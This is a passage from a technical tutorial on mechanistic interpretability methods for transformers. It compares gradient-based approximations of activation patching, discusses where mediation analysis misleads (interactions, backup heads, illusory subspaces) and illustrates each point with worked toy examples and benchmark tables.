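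One is saturated attention. Suppose a head at "were" attends only to the comma and one other position. Its weight on the comma is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the comma's match score minus the other position's. With the comma's clean key, $s$ is 6 and the weight is 0.998. With the corrupted key, $s$ is −2 and the weight is 0.12, a fall of 0.88. But the slope at $s = 6$ is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts that the drop of 8 in $s$ will lower the weight by only 0.02.

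The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights with the corrupted key or query and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. Doing this for every key and query takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The correction matters especially for positions that mediate by changing attention weights, such as "went" in the sentence about Mary and John, which acts through its key.

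The other situation is cancellation. Suppose a node raises the output by 10 along one route and lowers it by 9 along another, so its net effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the negative route by 10 per cent, the estimated net effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, one tenth of the true value.

AtP\* finds such nodes by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. If the negative route runs through layer 8, blocking layer 8 leaves only the positive 10. The method then averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a twelve-layer model where no other layer affects the two routes, this raises the node's score from 0.1 to 1.0. The score helps find candidates but no longer estimates an effect, since a node whose routes cancel perfectly would also score high.

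The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Of the three most serious misses that the procedure repaired in one test, two fit the explanation because the nodes' direct effects on the output were 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third node had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among indirect routes. The same would be true of the comma, because only the last position feeds the output directly.

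Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. It found the most important nodes with less compute than every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of nodes. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated. In prompts about cities and countries, the correction for saturation accounted for most of AtP\*'s improvement among attention nodes.

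They also propose patching random subsets of the low-ranked nodes to test for what the ranking has missed. If one of these nodes had a large effect, subsets containing it would change the output more than subsets without it. The comparison gives an upper limit on the size of a missed effect, provided that the effects of different nodes roughly add up.

These experiments used neurons and the separate parts of attention heads as nodes. Nanda suspected that the estimate would be worse for whole residual streams, because replacing an entire state is a larger change, which a straight line is less likely to fit. This concern applies to studies of mediating positions because they usually treat the whole state at the comma as the node.

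### Edges and averaged gradients

Edge attribution patching applies the formula to a connection. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output between the prompts by the gradient at $v$'s input:

$$(u_{\text{clean}} - u_{\text{corr}})^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}.$$

In the small network with three paths, where $w = z + 3x$ and $y = w + 4z$, the comma's state $z$ changes by 2. Its edge to "reviews" ($w$) scores 2 × 1 = 2 and its edge to the output scores 2 × 4 = 8, which matches the division from path patching. An edge score combines all paths that share the edge. For example, the edge from $w$ to $y$ scores 5, of which 2 came through the comma and 3 came directly from "great".

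*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes two versions that borrow from integrated gradients. Both average the gradient over several points between the two prompts instead of taking it at one end. In the attention example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points between 6 and −2 predicts a fall of 0.89, compared with the true 0.88.

One of the two versions interpolates the input embeddings, so all hidden states change together, and the compute it needs grows with the number of steps (five in the benchmark). In the film example, if the comma's state moves in step with the embedding, the comma scores 3 and the bypass 2. The scores add up to the total effect of 5 because the method divides the interaction of 2 equally between them. The comma's score is halfway between its noising and denoising effects.

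The other version interpolates the hidden states themselves, and the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers. If one moved a single node in enough small steps and left the rest of the run clean, the slopes would add up to exactly the patching effect.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the change in the hidden state but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. For a transformer, the propagation rules mostly consist of treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights, the number by which a normalisation step divides, and the factor by which an activation function scales its input. Relevance patching requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

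Relevance patching treats the length used in normalisation as a constant, which can make its predictions more or less accurate than the gradient's. In the earlier example, the model divides the state by its length, and the logit is the first number of the result. If the state changes from (3, 4) to (−3, 4), the logit falls by 1.2, from 0.6 to −0.6. The gradient of (0.128, −0.096) predicts a fall of only 0.77. Relevance patching keeps the length at 5, so its coefficient is (0.2, 0) and it correctly predicts a fall of 1.2. If the state instead changes from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the logit stays at 0.6. The gradient correctly predicts no change, whereas relevance patching predicts a rise of 0.6.

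Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the task with two names. Relevance patching agreed better with activation patching in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Agreement was also much better for the residual stream.

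Treating attention weights as constants would give a position such as "went" no credit for its effect through its key, which is the same drawback as in the sentiment experiments. A high correlation over all nodes does not rule out such misses, because a few nodes with large effects can dominate it.

### Splitting the gradient by route

The methods so far score nodes or edges, which many routes may share. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, instead divide an input word's gradient among routes. They choose a chain of nodes $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots, \pi_k$ from the word to the output and multiply the derivatives between neighbours in the chain:

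$$I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_z \prod_{i=2}^{k} \frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)}.$$

The average runs over inputs $z$ on a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. If two neighbours in the chain are several layers apart, the derivative between them includes all the routes connecting them. For the chain from "great" through the comma to the output, the product is 2 × 3 = 6 in network A and 0 × 3 = 0 in B and C.

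BERT has too many chains to test them all, so Lu and colleagues build one step by step, adding the node in each layer that carries the most influence. This can miss the strongest chain. If three chains with an influence of 2 each pass through one node, and one chain with an influence of 5 passes through another, the search picks the first node because its total is 6, and ends with a chain whose influence is 2.

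One test of BERT used sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from a missing "is" or "are". Information about whether the subject was singular or plural mostly stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where an attention head carried it to the missing word. Across all tasks, skip connections, which carry a state forward at the same position, made up 75.4 per cent of the nodes in the detailed routes.

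In one example with a plural subject, the strongest route from the word "that" went through the subject's position in the second-to-last layer. This is possible because BERT has no causal mask, so information can pass to earlier positions. The subject's position may therefore have relayed information from "that", but a saliency score for "that" would not have shown this.

These experiments used BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word, as the baseline. The scores therefore measure what a word contributes compared with an uninformative token, not the effect of changing "great" to "terrible". Using the corrupted prompt as the baseline and multiplying the result by the change in the word's embedding would estimate a path-specific effect of that change.

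### Methods without a second prompt

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scores every component with one forward and one backward pass on a single prompt. The method starts from the vector the model uses to compute the target word's logit and carries it backwards through the layers. At each position, this produces a direction that, to a linear approximation, raises the target logit. A component's score is the dot product of its state with that direction.

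In the backward pass, the method separates a control pathway from a content pathway. In attention, queries and keys form the control pathway, and values form the content pathway. Many recent MLPs have a similar structure, in which each neuron multiplies a gate by a content value. Multiplying the gradient by the input along each pathway would count such a product twice. If the gate is 3 and the content value is 2, the output is 6, but each factor appears to contribute 6. Jantsch and colleagues therefore give the pathways weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, each pathway would contribute 3.

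In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method ranked input tokens better overall than the gradient and attention methods in the comparison. On film reviews, its combined score was 30.2, against 11.9 for the next best method. This test zeroed the embeddings of chosen tokens and recorded the probability of the right answer, so it measures the importance of input words, not the role of intermediate positions.

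Without a second prompt, the score measures everything the comma's state contributes. Like gradient times activation, it would therefore rank the comma highest in network C, where the comma carries none of the effect. Multiplying the propagated direction by the difference in activations between two prompts would remove this error. Relevance patching does this with its coefficients.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also needs no corrupted prompt. The method computes gradients with respect to the model's weights over many paraphrases of the same task and uses directions that the paraphrases share to rank attention heads and MLP matrices. In GPT-2 small, the top-ranked heads belonged to the known circuit for the task with two names. But every token position uses the same weights, so the ranking cannot single out the comma.

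### The single best route

*RIFT* uses no gradients at all. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, treat the grid of positions and layers as an electrical network. The conductance of an edge is half the attention weight, averaged over heads, with another half added if the edge stays at the same position. Resistance is 1 divided by conductance. A token's score is the inverse of the lowest total resistance on any route from it to the last position:

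$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{\min_P \sum_{e \in P} 1/c_e}.$$

Suppose that in a two-layer model with three positions, the comma gives "great" a weight of 0.5 and the last word gives the comma a weight of 0.4. These two edges have resistances of 4 and 5, so the route through the comma has a total resistance of 9. If the last word gives "great" a weight of 0.1, the direct edge has a resistance of 20. The route through the comma has less resistance, so the score of "great" is 1/9.

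On 576 prompts that asked four models to retrieve something from a text, the scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effect of replacing each token. The effects of two different random replacements of the same token had correlations of 0.59 to 0.71, so 0.68 is fairly high. Much of the correlation came from picking out the passage that held the answer. Among the other tokens in the synthetic prompts, it was 0.19 to 0.33.

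Attention flow, which adds up the capacity of all routes, did much worse. In 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens from earliest to latest, because early tokens have more routes to the end.

The best route from the token that held the answer was a single jump to the last position in 94 to 100 per cent of prompts. This is weak evidence that relays are rare, because Jin and colleagues did not test the routes by intervention and most of their tasks only required the model to look up and copy a word. The score also favours a single jump, because a relay needs at least two. If one head out of sixteen gives a position a weight of 0.9 and the others give it none, the average weight is 0.06 and the resistance is about 36. A relay that used two such heads would score worse than a moderately strong direct connection even if it carried most of the effect.

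A method that measures the effect of a contrast between two prompts must give a score of zero to any state that is the same under both. One can test a method by checking its score for such a state, for example the comma's state in network C.

| Method | Needs a second prompt | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | yes | estimated effect of the contrast |
| AtP\* | yes | size of the contrast's effect, without its sign |
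| Edge attribution patching, both gradient versions | yes | estimated effect of the contrast through an edge |
| Relevance patching | yes | effect of the contrast, with attention weights held constant |
| Influence patterns | no, uses a mask token | contribution of a word along a route |
| Layer-wise target propagation | no | contribution of a whole state |
| RIFT | no | strength of the best connection |

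### Agreement with real interventions

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests whether the highest-scoring connections together reproduce the model's behaviour. It keeps a given share of the connections, patches all the others with values from a second prompt, and compares the resulting logit difference with the full model's. The scores below are the average gap over circuits of many sizes for the task with two names, where zero is the best score.

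| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The same, averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

Part of the gap between nodes and edges arises because including a node in the benchmark means including all its outgoing edges. Averaging the gradient did best overall, but on simple multiple-choice questions it worsened Qwen-2.5's score from 0.08 to 0.14.

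Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than its own approximation in Qwen-2.5. One possible reason is that exact patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Another is that even exact scores for single edges may not predict the effect of patching many edges together. A good circuit score is therefore not direct evidence that the individual estimates are accurate. The benchmark also does not test estimates for a particular token position, such as a comma, because its nodes are heads and MLPs without a position index.

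The choice of replacement values also mattered. In GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 with values from a second prompt and 0.28 with average values. The difference is partly because the evaluation also uses values from a second prompt, but it suggests that scores based on a contrast better explain that contrast.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching more directly, in two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", replacing a word with a synonym or deleting the text, and applied both methods to selected layers of the part that generates movements. The correlation between the two methods' results was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is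 not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.49).

The estimates for π0.5 were mostly too small, especially in early layers, and for reversed directions they could have the wrong sign. In four layers the estimate was slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, although patching showed clearly negative effects on the loss, down to about −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251 but hardly changed the ordinary correlation.

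Swapping "left" for "right" is the same kind of change as swapping "great" for "terrible", so using a minimal pair of prompts does not guarantee that the hidden states change little enough for a linear approximation to be accurate. Large nodes alone do not explain the result either, since Wulff and Cangelosi patched the same kind of node in both models. The models differ in several ways, so it is not possible to tell from the study which difference matters.

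The most extreme disagreement concerns a different quantity, each component's direct contribution, which *reward-lens* compares with patching in two models that score the quality of replies. This is the part of the final score that a component adds at the last position, without passing through any later component. On one pair of replies, the MLPs of layers 31, 30 and 29, the last three layers, had the largest direct contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 units. The largest patching effects were 30.3 and 11.5, for the MLPs of layers 0 and 1. Over six comparisons, each with one pair of replies and 64 components, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.445 to 0.125.

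This result shows why direct contributions cannot reveal a mediating position. The comma's states never feed the final score directly, so their direct contribution is always zero. The result does not count against attribution patching, because a gradient also includes the indirect routes through later layers.

The patching effect of 30.3 is almost five times the average difference of 6.4 between preferred and rejected replies in that category. Much of the effect may come from inserting states that do not match the surrounding text, rather than from whatever makes one reply better, because the two replies are different texts and the patch replaces a component's output along the whole sequence.

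### When to patch

Attribution patching is most reliable for sorting many small nodes, such as attention heads and neurons, when the researcher then patches the best candidates. More ambitious uses, such as reading percentages off a map of estimates, require evidence that the estimates agree with patching in the same model, on the same kind of node and for the same change of prompt. The robot study shows that agreement in one model does not carry over to another.

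A prompt pair that differs in one word makes it possible to check the gradient estimate without extra runs. Patching the embedding of the changed word must reproduce the total effect, which is already known from the two ordinary runs. If the total effect is 5 logits and the gradient estimate at that embedding is 1, the gradient approximates the effect poorly over that distance. A match is weaker evidence of accuracy, because errors along different routes can cancel.

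Low scores need checking as much as high ones, because saturated attention can hide a large effect. A researcher should therefore patch a comma's states before concluding that it does not relay the opinion. Patching is also needed when estimates from the clean and corrupted runs differ greatly. The difference may reflect a real interaction, as in the film example, or curvature that makes one or both estimates wrong, and only patching can distinguish the two.

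Researchers have little reason to estimate effects for short prompts. In the film sentence, only the eight unchanged positions between "great" and "were" can be mediators, so testing each at all twelve layers takes 96 patched runs per pair. For a written solution of 1,000 tokens, a 64-layer model computes 64,000 hidden states, one per token after each layer, and an estimate can narrow the search to a few hundred. Any position that a researcher then names as a mediator should still pass an exact patching test.

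## Where mediation analysis misleads

A patching experiment on the comma can support three conclusions: that the comma carries some of the effect of swapping "great" for "terrible", that this effect travels along a particular path through the comma, and that the comma's share is, say, 60 per cent. Few known problems threaten all three. Interaction mostly changes the percentage, backup components can hide a real mediator, and a badly chosen patch can make a position look like a mediator when it carries none of the effect.

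### Interaction between a mediator and its bypass

Let $x$ be the source word and $h = 2x$ the comma's state, and let the output be

$$y = 3h + x + 2hx.$$

Changing $x$ from 0 ("terrible") to 1 ("great") gives four possible outputs:

| | Comma from "great" ($h = 2$) | Comma from "terrible" ($h = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 11 | 1 |
| $x = 0$ | 6 | 0 |

The total effect is 11. Denoising $h$ raises the output from 0 to 6, and noising $h$ lowers it from 11 to 1. The pure direct effect is 1, so denoising and the pure direct effect together account for only 7 of the 11 units. The other 4 are the interaction effect, which comes from the term $2hx$ and appears only when $h$ and $x$ both have their "great" values.

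The comma's share is therefore 55 per cent by denoising and 91 per cent by noising. Both figures show that the comma mediates, so the interaction makes only the size of its share uncertain.

Interaction can also make one of the two estimates zero. With $y = 2hx$, noising gives 4 and denoising gives 0. With $y = h + 2x - hx$, noising gives 0 and denoising gives 2. An experimenter who patches in only one direction could miss the comma's effect. Patching in both directions avoids this problem.

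In these networks, $x$ lies both on the path through $h$ and on a bypass around it, which makes $x$ a recanting witness, like pneumonia in the AZT example. Patching lets us compute both mixed outputs, but it does not make the two estimates agree.

At every layer, the residual stream feeds each attention head and also flows past it, and later layers combine the head's output with the rest of the stream nonlinearly. For a head, the bypass consists of the skip connection and the other heads in the same layer. If the mediator is the comma's whole residual state, the comma's own skip connection is part of the mediator, and the bypass runs through the other token positions. For example, the last position may attend directly to "great" and combine that information with what it gets from the comma.

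### How much noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the noising estimate always equals the denoising estimate plus the interaction effect,

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0)) + Y(0,M(0)),$$

which in the example is 11 − 6 − 1 + 0 = 4. They also derive what determines its size. Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes that the new prompt causes in the mediator's output and in its bypass, and let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output. Then

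$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

$\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. In the example, $h$ changes by 2, $x$ changes by 1 and the mixed second derivative is 2, so the interaction is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves the mediator or the bypass unchanged, or if their effects add. Otherwise, the bound is small when the prompts are similar.

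To see how much this matters in practice, they patched every attention head in both directions and compared the two rankings:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Choosing between two names, with the names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing the end year of an event | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
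| Choosing between two names, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| The same | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing the end year of an event | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The film sentence swaps one adjective, which is encouraging because it resembles the tasks at the top of the table. But the gender-bias prompts also differ in a single word, so a one-word change is no guarantee. Benchmarks built on artificial models made with Tracr are even less reassuring, because they hardly test for the problem. Tracr compiles hand-written programs into transformers and stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every mediator and input pair.

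The estimates for a single head in GPT-2 small can be far apart. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. The ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name | 2.575 (rank 1) | 0.294 (rank 12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | copies the right name | 1.085 (rank 2) | −0.473 (rank 142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 (rank 133) | 1.214 (rank 1) | 1.236 |
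| L3H0 | detects the repeated name | 0.000 (rank 63) | 0.544 (rank 5) | 0.544 |

Inserting L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run supplies the correct name, which nothing else in that run provides. Corrupting L9H9 in a clean run has little effect, because the rest of the model still predicts that name. For L3H0, inserting the clean output has little effect and corrupting it has a large one, because its signal is useful only to other heads that are handling the same repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

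Removing the interaction amounts to using only denoising, which loses real parts of the mechanism. Denoising places only one of the nine heads that detect and track the repeated name among the top 26 heads, while noising places all nine there. But noising underrates other heads, moving four that resemble the name-copying heads from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a finding. They compare it to a study of a stomach infection in which alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. A single average effect would hide that pattern. A large interaction likewise indicates that a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Experimenters who have already patched in both directions can calculate the interaction without extra runs.

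Their recommendation is convincing, but averages can mislead here too. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts exceeded the size of its mean, so a mean interaction may describe few individual prompts.

### Backup components

Strong redundancy can hide a mediator completely from noising. Suppose the comma and the later word "reviews" both relay the opinion, with states $h_1$ and $h_2$ that are 1 for "great" and 0 for "terrible", and the output is $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$. Noising either state alone leaves the output at 1, so each scores zero, although together they carry the whole effect. Noising both reveals the effect, as does denoising either one. The relays in long split words are a milder case, since corrupting them together did more damage than the sum of the individual losses.

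Some components have little effect until another one fails, a behaviour known as self-repair. Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 small only after disabling the heads that normally copy the right name. A backup that is inactive in both ordinary runs carries none of the effect in those runs, but it can make the primary component look unimportant by taking over when an experimenter corrupts that component.

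Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that a negative interaction is not a reliable sign of redundancy. Three of the four backups that most resemble the name-copying heads have negative interactions, yet their noising effects changed by no more than 0.02 when the experimenters also corrupted the name-copying heads. Head L10H2 has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The noising effect of L11H2 changed sign, from −0.36 to 0.24. A head's interaction describes its relation to its whole bypass, so identifying which component backs up which requires patching them together.

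The same test can show overlap between whole layers. In GPT-2 small, ablating the second MLP lowered the model's score on the year task by 0.374, and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Whether a group of heads helps with a task can depend on the state of the other heads, even when the group is large. Corrupting the 118 heads outside the known name circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit's 26 heads are intact, but once those 26 are corrupted, the 118 work against the right answer.

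Redundancy weakens negative conclusions about a position much more than positive ones. If noising the comma changes nothing, the comma may still be one of several relays, whereas a changed answer is evidence that the comma is a relay even if there is a backup elsewhere. The film sentence has only eight positions between "great" and "were", so an experimenter can settle the matter by patching the columns of all 255 non-empty sets of these positions in both directions.

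*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post, describes several candidate subcircuits in a toy network that passed both basic tests perfectly. Their clean values restored the behaviour in a corrupted run, and their corrupted values destroyed it in a clean one. Only one stood out when the rest of the network was patched instead. The same test for the comma would involve patching everything downstream of "great" except the comma's column, to see how much of the effect the other positions can produce without it.

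In the post, node patching gave the same score to all versions of the best subcircuit that had the same nodes but different connections. Node patching can therefore support a claim about which nodes matter, but only path patching can support a claim about the connections between them.

### Searching over sets of components

Testing every set is impossible for larger collections, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search that accounts for interactions without listing all the sets.

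In a standard puzzle from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no effect. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

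In a model, the equivalent is to corrupt a set of components $M$ while pinning some later components $W$ at their clean values, so that they cannot compensate. The score is the average noising effect over many choices of $M$ and $W$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y(1, M(1), W(1)) - Y(1, M(0), W(1))\,\bigr].$$

Without pinning, the backup name-copying heads in GPT-2 small scored 0.74 and the primary ones 0.14. With this averaged score, the primary heads got 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

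Pinning also blocks any effect that really passes through the pinned component. If the opinion passes from the comma to "reviews", holding "reviews" at its clean value hides that route. The averaged score can therefore help locate components, but it is not the indirect effect of any one of them.

Their search algorithm, JuntaLearner, uses training to decide which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head an adjustable number that controls how likely the search is to select it.
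2. Draw several sets of the same size, corrupt all the heads in a set together, and measure the loss in logit difference.
3. Use gradients to make the heads in damaging sets more likely to appear again.
4. Repeat with smaller sets. The standard settings go from 20 heads to 1 in GPT-2 small, and from 142 to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B.
5. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded during training, after rescaling each step and limiting extreme values.

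The researchers tested the rankings on five tasks in each of three models. They measured how much performance was lost when they corrupted the top heads (removal), how much remained when they corrupted all the others (retention), and how far the removal effect exceeded the average damage to other tasks (specificity). The scores below give extra weight to small circuits, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Removal | Retention | Specificity |
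|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, the search was barely better than noising each head alone. The first row of the table overstates performance, because the researchers chose its settings using the same scores that the table reports. Their statistical model of the training runs gives better evidence for testing sets of heads. In that analysis, starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three scores in every model, compared with testing single heads throughout.

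The case for pinning is weaker. None of the standard settings uses it, and pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores (removal, retention and specificity) in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3-1.7B it improved specificity but reduced the other two. The search saves time on large models. On Llama's slowest task it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching of every head, but it was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

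Specificity should be measured separately from necessity, because a component can be necessary for a task just because nearly every task depends on it. Li and Subramani show this by zeroing circuits of attention heads and MLPs in five models. When they found the circuits by edge attribution patching with averaged gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points.

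In these experiments, JuntaLearner's candidates were attention heads, so the results do not identify token positions. One could instead use the columns of a long prompt as candidates, then apply exact patching to the best sets.

### States that no prompt produces

The definition of an indirect effect requires a mixed run, such as one in which an experimenter puts the comma's "terrible" state into the "great" prompt. Each state comes from a real sentence, but no sentence produces them together, so later layers may respond to the mismatch rather than to the opinion.

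A control patch can test whether the effect comes only from a mismatch between the patched state and the rest of the sentence. Replacing the comma's state with one from a sentence containing "wonderful" creates a mismatch without reversing the opinion. If that changes the logit difference as much as a state from a sentence containing "terrible" does, the original result is poor evidence that the comma carries the opinion. Busigin and Pinter used patches from unrelated words for the same purpose, and these had a much smaller effect than patches from the right words.

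Replacing a state with an average takes the experiment further from ordinary runs, because usually no prompt produces the average. Changing only part of a state has a similar problem, since the new part and the unchanged part may never occur together in an ordinary run. This is a particular risk with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the hidden state so that replacing the state's value along it with the value from another prompt produces that prompt's answer.

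In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine why swapping a network's state along one learned direction often changes the answer more than swapping the whole state. In one sentiment experiment by Tigges and colleagues, a learned direction recovered 109.8 per cent of the logit difference, while the whole state recovered exactly 100 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the last position's final state in Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film-review task. Swapping along it moved the answer by three times the total effect of changing the prompt.

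To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state. If one direction has 300 per cent of the whole effect, the remainder must have about −200 per cent. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour such directions, whether or not they isolate the opinion better. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, from the largest possible effect to the total effect, most of the excess over 100 per cent disappeared.

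At the last position, this only inflates the size of a real effect. Elsewhere it can make a position look like a mediator when it isn't one. Learned directions changed the output, mostly by altering attention, at some combinations of position and layer where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz had also tried patching those states together with another part of the same layer, so a simple backup is unlikely to explain the difference.

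Experimenters should never conclude that a position matters from a learned direction alone. They should also patch the whole state at the same place, and if patching along the direction has a larger effect, the excess needs another explanation.

### Directions that open a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way in which a direction can produce a convincing but misleading effect. Their smallest example has three hidden numbers and computes $y = x$:

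$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

$h_1$ records $x$, but the output does not depend on $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is zero for every input. Only $h_3$ appears to carry the effect.

If we now run the network with $x = 1$ and patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, using values from a run with $x = 0$, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls from 1 to 0. The patch reproduces the entire effect without changing $h_3$. It uses the difference in $h_1$ to move $h_2$ to a value that no input produces.

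The rule about perpendicular parts explains the result. Patching along this direction lowers the output by 1, and so does patching $h_3$. Patching along the remaining perpendicular direction raises it by 1, so the three effects add up to the correct total decrease of 1. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has no effect, because $h_2$ then keeps its ordinary value of zero.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They swapped the first two names in the sentence about Mary and John. They then trained one direction inside the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last position. The figures show how much each patch reduced the logit difference, with 100 per cent meaning a reduction to zero.

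| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part in the MLP is the part that the output matrix maps to zero, and in the residual stream it is the part that doesn't affect the name-copying heads' queries. Removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect in the MLP but little of the effect in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that a successful patch in the MLP is weak evidence of a learned mechanism.

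They count the direction in the residual stream as a success. It is close to the direction that the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, and it clearly separates the two orders of names. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's standard, its effect is still somewhat inflated, since 140.7 exceeds 123.6, but the direction itself can still be genuine.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion. The test could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the examples with advancing the field.

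The toy network partly supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so the distinction there is artificial. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. This reasonably defends the MLP example, where patching the whole state gave no positive effect, but it does not define a faithful direction in general.

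This dispute hardly affects the result of patching the comma's whole state. That patch leaves none of the old state to combine with the new, so it cannot open a dormant route in this way. The dispute does matter for the more specific claim that the comma carries the opinion along a certain direction. To support that claim, an experimenter should compare patching the direction with patching the whole state, remove any part of the direction that later computation ignores, and check that the patched values occur in ordinary runs.

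### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts at the last token of a subject's name, and also developed a method for changing them. ROME edits an MLP's output matrix by adding a simple correction,

$$W' = W + ab^\top,$$

where the vector $b$ determines which inputs trigger the correction and $a$ determines what it adds. If tracing shows where a model retrieves a fact, that seems the natural place to edit it.

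The places where causal tracing locates a fact do not match well with the places where editing the model changes that fact. Hase and colleagues found in 2023, as Makelov and colleagues recount, that edits can succeed in layers where the model does not appear to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the fact is stored there, and tracing need not identify the best place to edit.

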